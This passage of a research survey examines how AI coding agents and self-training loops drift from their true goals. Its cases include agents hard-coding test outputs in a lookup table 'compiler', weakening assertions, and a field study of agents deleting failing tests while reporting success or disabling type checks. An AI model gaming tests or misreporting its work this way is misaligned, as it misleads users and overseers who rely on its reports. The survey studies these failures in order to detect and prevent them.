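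The same scanner supplied the feedback and the final score, so these gains may include reward hacking. A model could pass the scan by removing the flagged code along with something the user needed, and the study didn't test whether the revised programs still worked. The study would also have missed a deleted safeguard of the kind Chen and colleagues describe.

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) gives more detail on what repairs break. Its loop also fed scanner findings back to a model, for up to five rounds, but the code described cloud computing setups. The average share of security checks passed rose from 73.2% to a peak of 83.4% in round 4. Even so, 13.8% of 5,968 chains had at least one check that passed in one version and failed in the next.

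A stricter count reduces that figure to 3.3%. It ignores cases where the same check passes for one part of the setup and fails for another. Agyekum and Santos prefer it as a conservative estimate, but acknowledge that it misses real damage. If a setup has two encrypted storage areas and a rewrite removes encryption from one of them, the strict count shows no regression.

Under the looser count, 36.6% of the broken checks later passed again, so a single failure is a poor reason to abandon a chain. Earlier studies of this kind of code used a common measure, the best score so far, which hides these failures because it never falls, even if the latest version is worse.

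Some repairs also add new flaws. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 security failures in agents' code that had passed its checks. In 52 of them, the repair introduced a vulnerability that wasn't in the original code.

### What could explain the different results?

| Study | Starting code | What the model received each round | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues | No known flaws | A general request | 10 | More flaws in later rounds |
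| Chen and colleagues | Programs with working defenses | A general request | 10 | 43.7% of GPT-4o chains ended worse |
| Agyekum and Santos | A model's first draft | Scanner findings | Up to 5 | Higher pass rate, some regressions |
| Datta and colleagues | A model's first draft | Scanner findings | 3 | 8.7 points more secure |

The starting point probably explains much of the difference, since a program with no known flaws can't improve by these measures, whereas a first draft with obvious flaws can. The feedback matters too, because naming a specific flaw makes it clear what the model should fix, as when Lee and colleagues named the failed items in *RefineBench*.

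The two most opposed results may differ because the studies ran different numbers of rounds. When Shukla and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make code more secure, 27% of rounds produced a net improvement, mostly in rounds 1 to 3. Later rounds introduced subtler flaws that outweighed these gains. Datta and colleagues stopped after round 3, so they may have missed a similar decline.

The kind of request also matters. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) turned single coding tasks into three-turn conversations with the same final goal, then tested the code for correctness and security. Claude Opus 4 produced correct and secure code for 51.9% of the single requests. This fell to 30.8% when the user added functionality turn by turn, but only to 47.7% when the user asked the model to reorganize the code.

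Most of that loss was in correctness. Among the programs that worked, the share that was insecure rose from about 20% to 32% when functionality grew over several turns, but stayed at about 19% when the code was only reorganized. Longer input doesn't explain the drop, because in a subset of the tasks, o4-mini scored 56.8% on single requests and 58% after two unrelated turns, but 38.7% when the turns built on each other.

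It is less clear whether smaller edits would help. In the cloud setups, steps that broke a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other steps. This suggests that large rewrites are riskier, although harder repairs may also need larger rewrites. But Rawal and colleagues found that six models did worse when they wrote only the changes instead of the whole program. GPT-4o's share of correct and secure code fell from 40.1% to 29.1%, while o3's fell by only about 2 points. Some models may have done worse because they are bad at writing edits in the required format.

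### Structural decay in newer agents

Code can also become harder to maintain without gaining a known vulnerability. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SlopCodeBench* with 36 programming problems split into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an agent receives new requirements and must extend its own earlier code without seeing the previous conversation or the tests. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later requires support for other languages and automatic fixes.

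Their main measure, structural erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function:

mass of a function = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

For example, a function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If ten simple functions have a combined mass of 200, erosion is 0.5. Adding a feature to the large function might raise its CC to 25 and its length to 144 lines, which increases its mass to 300 and erosion to 0.6. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns.

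Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had written almost identical code for each of seven command options instead of writing one shared function.

Human code decayed less. Erosion rose in 53% of 473 open-source Python projects and averaged 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents' code. The comparison is rough because a checkpoint adds a set of requirements, while a change to a human project may be a small fix.

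Asking for clean code gave the agents a better start but usually didn't stop the decay. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.4 was the only model whose code improved from start to finish with this prompt.

Newer agents have not solved the problem. On the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra has an erosion score of 0.56 at its highest effort setting, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 0.47. GPT-6 Astra has become concise, with a verbosity of 0.16, slightly below the human average of 0.19, but it has not spread complexity more evenly. These scores are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether the code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

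Erosion is a poor predictor of failure. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was only −0.02, compared with −0.21 for the number of lines. Tests of error handling give more direct evidence of trouble with safeguards. The agents passed 80.1% of these tests at the first checkpoint and 62.2% at the last, while their pass rate on the broader functionality tests fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%. Orlanski and colleagues count tests from earlier checkpoints separately, so the drop in error handling suggests that agents had more trouble adding new safeguards as their code grew, not that they removed old ones. Later checkpoints may also have required more difficult error handling.

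## Can a coding agent pass every visible test while moving away from the specification?

A coding agent typically writes a program, runs the tests it has been given, and revises the code until they pass. The test pass rate is the proxy score, and the origin is the specification, a written description of what the software must do. Few people have time to read tens of thousands of lines of generated code, so a passing test report may be the only evidence they look at. Several experiments show that nearly all the tests can pass when the program is incomplete, and occasionally when almost none of it has been written.

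### Testing features separately and together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks that each require an agent to build a complete system. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. The agent receives the specification, starter code and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests check whether the features work in combination. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test may need all three in one query.

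The main measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The hidden tests should add no new requirement. According to the specification, people will use the features together, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests. A database that can join tables and group rows, but can't group the rows of joined tables, doesn't meet the specification. One agent built such a database, which passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, because the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

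### A gap can come from inability

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap. A positive gap isn't always evidence of gaming, though they treat it as such. In their own case studies, they describe the faulty database as a natural result of working through one test at a time, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare. An agent can see and fix failures on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones, so an honest agent of limited ability would have a gap too.

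The clearest example is Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers never used SpecBench, so the model can't have gamed the visible tests. The compiler scored 97.8% on those tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The developers had relied on a suite of more than 900 valid programs, which doesn't test whether the compiler rejects invalid ones. SpecBench's visible compiler tests cover features such as arithmetic and pointers, so its 61 hidden tests of invalid programs fit poorly with the claim that hidden tests only combine what the visible ones check.

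Newer agents fail in a similar way even when they can't see the official tests and so can't game them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, had ten agents build 73 software features in stages. The agents passed 62.7% of the first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%. After a failed stage, agents got the next stage's new behavior right 22.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% after a successful one. Features that are hard at every stage may explain part of that difference. But in about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error, so it kept building on faulty code.

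### What widens the gap

Larger programs had larger gaps. At the 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. By that estimate, doubling the size adds about 8 points, and going from the smallest task to the largest adds about 50. The widest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000.

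Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so the trend is a poor guide to any single project. It also comes from comparing different tasks, so it doesn't show that the gap widens as one program grows. Sparser testing of the larger tasks could explain part of the trend. The small tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, and the large ones average 54 for 45,600 lines, so tests per thousand lines drop from about ten to about one. A team that added tests as its code grew might see a much weaker trend.

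Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. Stronger and weaker models had almost the same visible test scores, so a company that switched to a cheaper, weaker model could get a worse product with almost no change in its test report.

Zhao and colleagues also compared three methods of choosing which version to revise next. Linear search always revises the latest version. Autoresearch follows a single chain but keeps the version with the best visible score, and AIDE builds a branching tree and extends its most promising version. None was reliably better. Anthropic's Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three. OpenAI's Codex had its widest gap with Autoresearch, while the open-source agent OpenCode had its widest with AIDE.

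Longer searches did not close the gap either. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the gap at the 90th percentile often grew.

### How a search passed over a working compiler

One of the Codex runs shows how selection alone can cause drift. The task was to build a compiler for the C programming language, and AIDE's tree came to include these two versions:

| Version | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
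|---|---|---|---|
| Working compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

To make the second version, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a compiler already installed on the machine, and stored the results. The resulting "compiler" identifies a test program by its hash, a short code computed from the program's text, and returns the stored output, so it can't compile any other program.

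AIDE selected the lookup table because its visible score was 44 points higher. This is a clear case of reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it. The agent could still write a compiler, and the better version was still in the tree, so the selection rule alone moved the result away from the specification.

Checking the visible score at each step would have made this worse. The check would have accepted the lookup table as an improvement, then blocked any return to the working compiler as a loss of 44 points. Keeping old versions helps only if something other than the proxy score ranks them. Here, running the hidden tests on both versions would have ranked the working compiler first.

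The same selection rule may explain why longer searches can do more harm. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of producing an exploit that outscores every honest version. The chance of finding at least one is about 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100, even though the model becomes no more likely to produce one at any given step. Once the search finds an exploit that scores 97%, an honest version has to score higher than that to replace it.

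A reviewer who opened the code would immediately recognize a 2,900-line table of answers. That fits Gabor and colleagues' finding that, when cheating was blatant, hidden tests added very little to what a model judge already caught. Hidden tests are more useful for the database, which is harder for a judge to assess because each piece of its code looks reasonable alone.

### More visible tests helped one task and hurt another

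An obvious remedy is to show the agent some tests that combine features. When Zhao and colleagues did this, keeping the hidden tests the same, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, widened by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others.

Their explanation is that the database agent was capable of making the features work together but had no failing test showing that they didn't. In a compiler, the parts depend on each other so closely that a change made for one test can break another, and the agent struggled to satisfy the larger set. This is plausible, but the change in the gap can't confirm it, because a gap can widen when the hidden score falls or when the visible score rises and the hidden score stays the same. The database result is also less precise than it looks, because that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 points, so the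 improvement amounts to about three tests.

### Faster kernels, slower training

*SpecBench* includes an earlier study by the same team that measured optimization instead of construction. In one part, three models tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that carry out the heavy arithmetic in machine learning. The proxy score was the speed of the kernel alone, while the true objective was the speed of training a whole model with the new kernel. In the other part, the models wrote algorithms for ten problems such as scheduling and packing, and could see their scores on only some of the test cases.

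In 73.8% of the kernel optimizations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimizations, the proxy score improved and the true score did not. Some exploits were crude, such as disabling the calculations that a model needs to learn. But the count also includes any kernel that really was faster without measurably improving training, which isn't cheating and may happen because training spends little time on that kernel.

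After 10 steps, the share of kernel tasks with a proxy gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher. Most of the real gains seem to come early, after which the search mainly finds changes that help only the proxy.

Asking the model to review its own history for signs of cheating had erratic effects. With a 15% chance of a review after each step, the rate of proxy-only gains on kernels fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, but with a 10% or 20% chance it didn't fall. Reviews triggered by a jump in the score lowered the rate on kernels to 59.1% but raised it on algorithms from 44.1% to 64.8%. There's no obvious reason why 15% would work when 10% and 20% don't, so a designer shouldn't count on this method.

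### Correct behavior in the wrong place

Hidden tests can also miss drift if they check the wrong kind of requirement. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) at Microsoft asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a package that other programmers can reuse. The 222 tests checked the behavior of a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. The agents could never read the tests, but in 12 of the 18 runs they could run them and see which ones failed.

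In the six runs without this access, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. With access, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. The twelfth passed 161, and its agent never ran the tests. But in 7 of the 11 runs that passed 221 or 222, the page had its own copy of at least one function that belonged in the library, such as sorting. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, but the agent still reported that it had implemented the library.

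Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing parts of the library with code that does nothing and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so the page can't have been using the library's version. In a Claude Opus 4.7 run with the same perfect score, 12 of the 29 failed. The same technique could reveal that a program no longer calls a security safeguard that is still in its files.

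More tests of the page's behavior wouldn't have exposed the missing library, because the page behaved correctly. Test access sometimes helped, though. In four Claude runs with access, the agent passed all 222 tests and fully used the library, a better result than in any run without access. The study covers one task and two models, so it can't show how common the problem is.

### When the loop can rewrite its tests

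If a loop can edit the tests as well as the code, it can raise its pass rate by weakening the assertions, the lines that state what the result should be. *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap* (Li, Yu and Yuan, 2026) gives an example from ChatAssert, a system that writes an assertion, runs the test and rewrites the assertion if it fails. The first version required exactly one connection in a pool named "default", and it failed because the name was wrong. The second required more than zero connections in the same pool and failed too. The third required only that the object managing the pools exists, so it passes even if the program counts its connections incorrectly. A good repair would have corrected the pool's name and still required exactly one connection.

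To measure how much weaker repaired assertions are, Li and colleagues planted small faults in the programs and counted how many each test caught, as a percentage of the number that a human-written assertion caught. They compared ChatAssert with a single attempt by the same model:

| Model and method | Tests that pass | Faults caught, problems every method passed | Faults caught, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
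| Qwen3-Coder-30B, one attempt | 55.0% | 92.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, ChatAssert | 68.4% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, one attempt | 61.4% | 91.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ChatAssert | 73.2% | 86.3% | 61.6% |

On the problems that every method passed, the ChatAssert tests' fault detection rate was about 5 percentage points lower. This loss is larger than it sounds, because even an assertion that is always true scores about 40% on these problems. Many faults make the test crash before it reaches the assertion. The assertion itself adds only about 50 points, and ChatAssert lost about a tenth of them.

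Across all problems, though, ChatAssert caught more faults, because a test that fails on a correct program gets no credit. Its users would get more working tests, though each would be a little weaker. The comparison is also between two methods, not between the same assertions before and after repair. Assertions that first passed in later rounds were weaker, but they may belong to harder problems.

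Repair seems avoidable in this setting. When Li and colleagues gave the model the relevant code and some values from the running program before it wrote anything, it passed more tests in one attempt than ChatAssert did with repairs. Its assertions were also at least as strong as those from the plain single attempt.

All of these experiments assume that the program is correct and therefore treat any failing assertion as wrong. In a loop that revises both the program and its tests, a failing test may have found a real bug, and weakening the assertion would hide it. As *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, points out, the pass rate is the same whether an assertion was corrected or weakened. An origin check could run the original assertions on the new code, or plant the same faults again and see whether the revised tests still catch them.

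Weakened tests may be rare with better models. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) studies a related task, updating old tests after a program changes, with models including GPT-5.4. A model judge and a human inspector gave the same verdict on 375 of 382 repairs, and only 7 of those 375 had weakened the test. The low rate is encouraging, but the agreement is weak evidence that the judge can detect weakening, because a judge that approved every repair would have agreed with the human at least 96% of the time.

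### Better feedback or just more attempts?

Faulty scoring can also make revised tests look better than they are. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two small models write tests for programming-contest problems. One accepted solution supplied the correct output for each test, and a set of tests scored higher the more faulty programs it rejected. Generating variations of the models' first test inputs appeared to raise the score by 10.6 to 13.4 points.

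Nearly all of this gain was false. Liang and colleagues ran the same inputs through other accepted solutions and threw out any test where the solutions gave different outputs. The change in score was then between −1.5 and +2.2 points. Two reviewers judged about 94% of the discarded inputs invalid, for example because they were outside the range the problem allows. Correct programs can give different outputs for such inputs.

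Asking the model from scratch three times beat asking it once and adding variations by 6.0 to 18.8 points. Both methods had nine candidate tests, but their budgets were otherwise unequal because the first method made three model calls instead of one.

A second experiment used a real revision loop of three rounds, in which each model received feedback on which faulty programs its earlier tests had caught. As a control, Liang and colleagues ran the same loop with that feedback shuffled. Compared with shuffled feedback, accurate feedback raised one model's final score by 0.1 points and lowered the other's by 0.5. A follow-up on new problems was inconclusive. Feedback may still help stronger models or help on other tasks, but an improvement over three rounds does not by itself show that the model learned from the feedback.

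Each independent attempt also starts from the original request, so it can't inherit an earlier attempt's mistakes. Choosing the attempt with the best score on the visible tests could still select one that passes them with a lookup table.

### Overstated success in real coding sessions

Benchmarks put agents under unusual pressure, whereas *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the AI research organization Transluce, covers about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A model judge looked for overselling, in which the agent describes its work as more complete or better tested than it is, and for monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check on its work without permission. A second model then challenged every case that the judge rated severe.

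| Sessions | Severe overselling | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Transluce | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The rate of around 2% that Transluce's summary gives for each behavior applies only to SWE-chat. Over both collections, each rate is about 1%. One SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit review rules for the agents to break.

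In one session, an agent converting a set of tests to a new format deleted one that it couldn't get to pass. It noted the deletion in its private reasoning but told the user that it had converted the tests. In another session, an agent turned off type checking (which catches mismatched kinds of data) at the top of the test files in two directories instead of fixing the errors.

These rates probably underestimate how often agents overstate their success. A case counted as severe only if it was blatant or seriously harmful, and Zhang's team tuned the judge to avoid false accusations. They also found omissions, such as a review the agent never ran, harder to detect because this requires checking the whole session. The rates are per session, not per revision, so they don't show whether agents become less honest as a chain of revisions gets longer.

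Some failures are visible in the agent's own records. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) includes a sample of 300 requests that coding agents failed. In at least 43 of them, a test that failed in the official grading had already appeared in the agent's test output, where its last reported result was also a failure. A simple script that reads the test output could have flagged those 43 before anyone accepted the work, without a hidden test or a judge.

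## What happens when a model trains on tasks or grades it produces itself?

Each round of self-training changes the model's weights, the numbers that control its behavior, so a mistake in one round can affect everything the model does later, including how it writes tasks and grades answers. Judging in a new conversation removes the context a judge shares with the author, but the judge still has the weights that earlier rounds produced. A clean restart requires a saved copy of an earlier model, whereas a coding agent can start again from the original request because its earlier attempts haven't changed the model.

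These loops use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. Rewards the model produces itself often work well at first, but in longer runs several research teams have seen the reward keep rising while accuracy falls, a pattern they call collapse.

### One round of self-play

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a self-play system for mathematics with no human-written problems and no outside source of answers. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. A round works as follows:

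1. The Challenger writes problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, which the system treats as correct.
2. The Challenger trains on a reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the ten answers that match the label. The reward peaks at p = 0.5. A penalty discourages near-duplicate problems.
3. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the system keeps those with three to seven matching answers out of ten.
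4. The Solver trains on these problems, earning 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

This design favors problems on which the Solver gives inconsistent answers, and a majority vote is least reliable there. If the most common answer appears in only three of ten attempts, the Solver trains on a label that differs from its other seven answers.

To measure the damage, Huang and colleagues compared the labels for 200 problems from each of the first three rounds with GPT-4o's answers. The results for a model with 4 billion parameters were:

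| Training steps | Labels that matched GPT-4o | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 42.6 |
| 15 (round 1) | 79% | 48.1 |
| 30 (round 2) | 69% | 48.4 |
| 45 (round 3) | 63% | 49.1 |
| 60 (round 4) | – | 46.5 |

Label accuracy was already falling in rounds 2 and 3, while the test score was still rising. All three rounds would have passed a step check on the score.

Errors by GPT-4o may explain some of the fall in label accuracy. The problems became harder, with one fixed Solver's accuracy dropping from 59% on the first set to 47% on the third, and GPT-4o probably made more mistakes on them too. "Collapse" also overstates the drop in scores, since the model was still 3.9 points better after round 4 than before training. Two smaller models peaked earlier but also stayed well above their starting scores.

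### One round of majority voting

A simpler loop uses existing problems and leaves only the grading to the model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied this with about 17,000 mathematics problems. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The model answers each problem eight times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. Training then makes that answer more likely.

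Let q be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. Suppose a round optimizes the reward fully, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous model. The new probability is:

q′ = q·e^(1/β) / (q·e^(1/β) + 1 − q)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, a probability of 40% grows to 57%, 73% and 84% over three rounds. Real training moves only part of the way each round, but the effect is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

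He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving it every time. This helps explain the early gains, because a majority vote is usually right more often than a single answer. In a related test that rewarded confidence instead of agreement, they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. For only three of the problems, training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct.

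But the proof doesn't explain the later collapse. If the majorities never changed, accuracy on the training problems would level off at the accuracy of the first votes. In some runs, agreement between the reward and the truth fell almost to zero, so correct majorities must have turned into wrong ones. This likely happened because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one changes its answers to others.

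### The reward rises while accuracy falls

He and colleagues tracked four quantities:

- The majority-vote reward, which is the loop's proxy score.
- Reward accuracy, the share of answers that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the known correct answer.
- Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its choices of the next word.
- Validation score, the model's accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

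At first, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on majority votes did at least as well as one trained on correct answers. Its reward then kept rising while its reward accuracy and validation score fell. Varying four training settings across five kinds of self-made reward changed when the decline began, but performance eventually fell with nearly every combination. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

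The five rewards failed in different ways. With majority voting, the decline was gradual. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition. Answer length and repetition are therefore useful to monitor, and both can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

Runs on 32 or 128 problems were exceptions and stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. One model that had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning also kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout, while the accuracy of a related base model fell close to zero by step 200.

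### Which signal moves first?

Entropy falls early, but it is a poor warning sign. It fell faster under majority voting than under training on correct answers, and He and colleagues also link this fall to the early improvement. They describe reward accuracy and validation scores as declining together, so their account doesn't show which falls first. The clearest evidence on timing comes from *R-Zero*, where label accuracy fell at least two rounds before the test score.

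Low label accuracy can still cause a false alarm, because a model can improve even when its labels are wrong. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that its majority answer to each was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, but the model's scores on other problems had improved. In another test, a model checked its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200 and then recovered, while true performance kept rising.

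Calculating reward accuracy also requires some known answers. A labeled sample of 200 problems has a margin of error of about 6 points, small enough to detect the drop from 79% to 63% in *R-Zero* but too large to detect a drop of 3 points.

### Known answers for one prompt in a hundred

Known answers can also go into the reward itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (RLME), Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had a model solve grade-school mathematics problems and then judge its own solutions. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as quickly as in training with correct answers.

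When training continued much longer, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Accuracy also peaked and then declined with two judges whose weights never changed, so a drifting judge can't be the whole explanation. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model found phrases that most of the judges accepted.

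Showing the judge the correct answer on a small share of the prompts worked better. Accuracy stayed stable when this share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. The model writing the solutions isn't shown which prompts these are, so it can't exploit the judge only on the others.

The logarithm may explain why 1% is enough. Suppose a trick raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on an ordinary prompt, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. On a prompt where the judge has the correct answer, a wrong solution might get a probability of only 0.0001, which lowers the reward by about 9. One such prompt would cancel nearly all of the trick's gains on the other 99. A judge that gave only a yes or no would not impose such a large penalty. The evidence comes from one set of problems with whole-number answers, and essays and research plans have no comparable answer key.

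Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, try to prevent collapse without known answers. They argue that a model that sees only one version of a problem can settle on an answer that is consistent but wrong. In their first method, the model answers both a problem and a reworded copy, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. In their second method, the labels come from a teacher, which is a slowly updated average of the model's successive versions. A third method combines the two.

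The results were better than plain majority voting on some tests but not all. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the first method scored 93.7% on grade-school problems, compared with 89.8% for majority voting and 87.3% for training on correct answers. On harder competition problems, the three methods scored between 13.3% and 15.1%, below both majority voting (15.8%) and training on correct answers (17.2%).

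Zhang and colleagues report stable training, but neither method ties the model to a fixed reference point. An error that survives rewording still earns a reward, and the teacher gradually follows the student. If each step averaged the teacher's weights with the student's, giving the teacher 99% of the weight, the original teacher would contribute only half of the average after 69 steps. Neither method was among the five rewards that He and colleagues tested, so it is unclear whether longer training would eventually cause a collapse with these methods too.

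### Checking the tasks and checking the answers

A self-play loop can go wrong because its tasks are bad or because its grades are wrong. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two causes separately. One 4-billion-parameter model acted as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it wrote a short Python program and an input, and as solver, it predicted the program's output.

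A data gate ran each task's program twice and admitted the task to the training pool only if both runs finished with the same output. Reward grounding was a separate choice. A grounded solver earned a reward for predicting the real output, while an ungrounded solver's reward was the share of its 16 answers that agreed. The proposer earned more when the solver failed. Failure was judged against the real output for a grounded proposer and against the proposer's own claimed output for an ungrounded one.

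Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one whole-number output. The results on test problems were:

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Real output | Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
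| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | Real output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

Every version learned with the gate on, but every Python version fell almost to zero when the gate was off, even when the solver's reward used real outputs.

Solvers rewarded for agreement failed because they learned to agree on wrong answers. The gap between their agreement and their true accuracy reached about 1, the maximum, within roughly 200 steps. Grounded solvers failed because the proposer began writing programs whose output could change from run to run, which left no reliable answer to learn. In the artificial language, which rules out such programs, grounded solvers stayed near their starting level without a gate.

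The experiment by Pu and colleagues supports their conclusion that stability depends on the gate rather than the reward, but only for the settings they tested. The mathematics problems that He and colleagues used all had known correct answers, so bad tasks can't explain why majority voting collapsed on them. The gated runs were also fairly short. They covered at most 5,600 tasks (700 steps of eight tasks each), while the most stable run by He and colleagues went through roughly 68,000 before it collapsed. A gate may therefore delay this kind of collapse without preventing it.

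### How much can the gate leak?

Pu and colleagues also varied the leakage rate, the probability that the gate admits a program that fails its check. The share of bad tasks in the training pool can be higher than this rate because it also depends on how many programs fail. If 80 of 100 programs fail, a gate with a 5% leakage rate admits four of them along with the 20 good ones, so one in six admitted tasks is bad.

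The experiments covered seven leakage rates with both roles ungrounded. At 5% leakage, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but the Python test score barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. The score was still 65.1% at 20% leakage, but only 0.4% at 40%.

A broader average that included other kinds of test hid this failure. At 40% leakage, the average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting level of 31.3%, even though the model had almost completely lost the skill it was practicing. A monitor therefore needs to report that skill separately.

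These results show which signal is more sensitive to leakage, but not which moves first during a run. Another experiment, in which Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then set the leakage rate to 5%, gives some information about timing. The model matched a run with a strict gate until step 400, but by step 450 it scored 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the strict run. A test that stopped at step 400 would have missed the harm. Oddly, the same leakage rate had done almost no damage when it applied from the start, so results may vary a lot between runs.

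### When a grounded proposer makes matters worse

Without a gate, and with a solver that earned rewards for agreement, the Python run with a grounded proposer, which had access to real outputs, collapsed sooner than the run with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, since access to real outputs should make a proposer safer. They suggest that the grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to reach agreement without being right.

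The evidence for a general paradox is thin. Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in how fast they got there. In the artificial language, the run with a grounded proposer finished at 38%, better than the ungrounded run's 18%. The explanation also conflicts with the paper's own claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. With the gate on, the grounded proposer did no harm. The result is still a useful warning that real answers in the task-setting role don't correct false grades in the solving role.

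### When an outside checker settles each answer

The best Python score came from the run with a gate and real outputs in both roles. *Absolute Zero* also uses Python as its outside checker. Zhao and colleagues trained its model only on coding tasks, but the model improved at mathematics too. He and colleagues point out that such a checker doesn't get worse as the model changes. The same is true of software that checks formal proofs.

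An outside checker prevents false grades, but it doesn't guarantee continued progress or the best short-term results. In the fully grounded run, learning slowed after about 160 steps and stagnated after about 440, as useful new tasks ran out. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.9 in mathematics with *R-Zero* and 46.4 with *Absolute Zero*, although *Absolute Zero* had trained it on code.

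For questions that code can't settle, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes two alternatives: SPICE, which bases questions and answers on a large collection of documents, and R-Few, which adds human-written examples to *R-Zero*'s loop.

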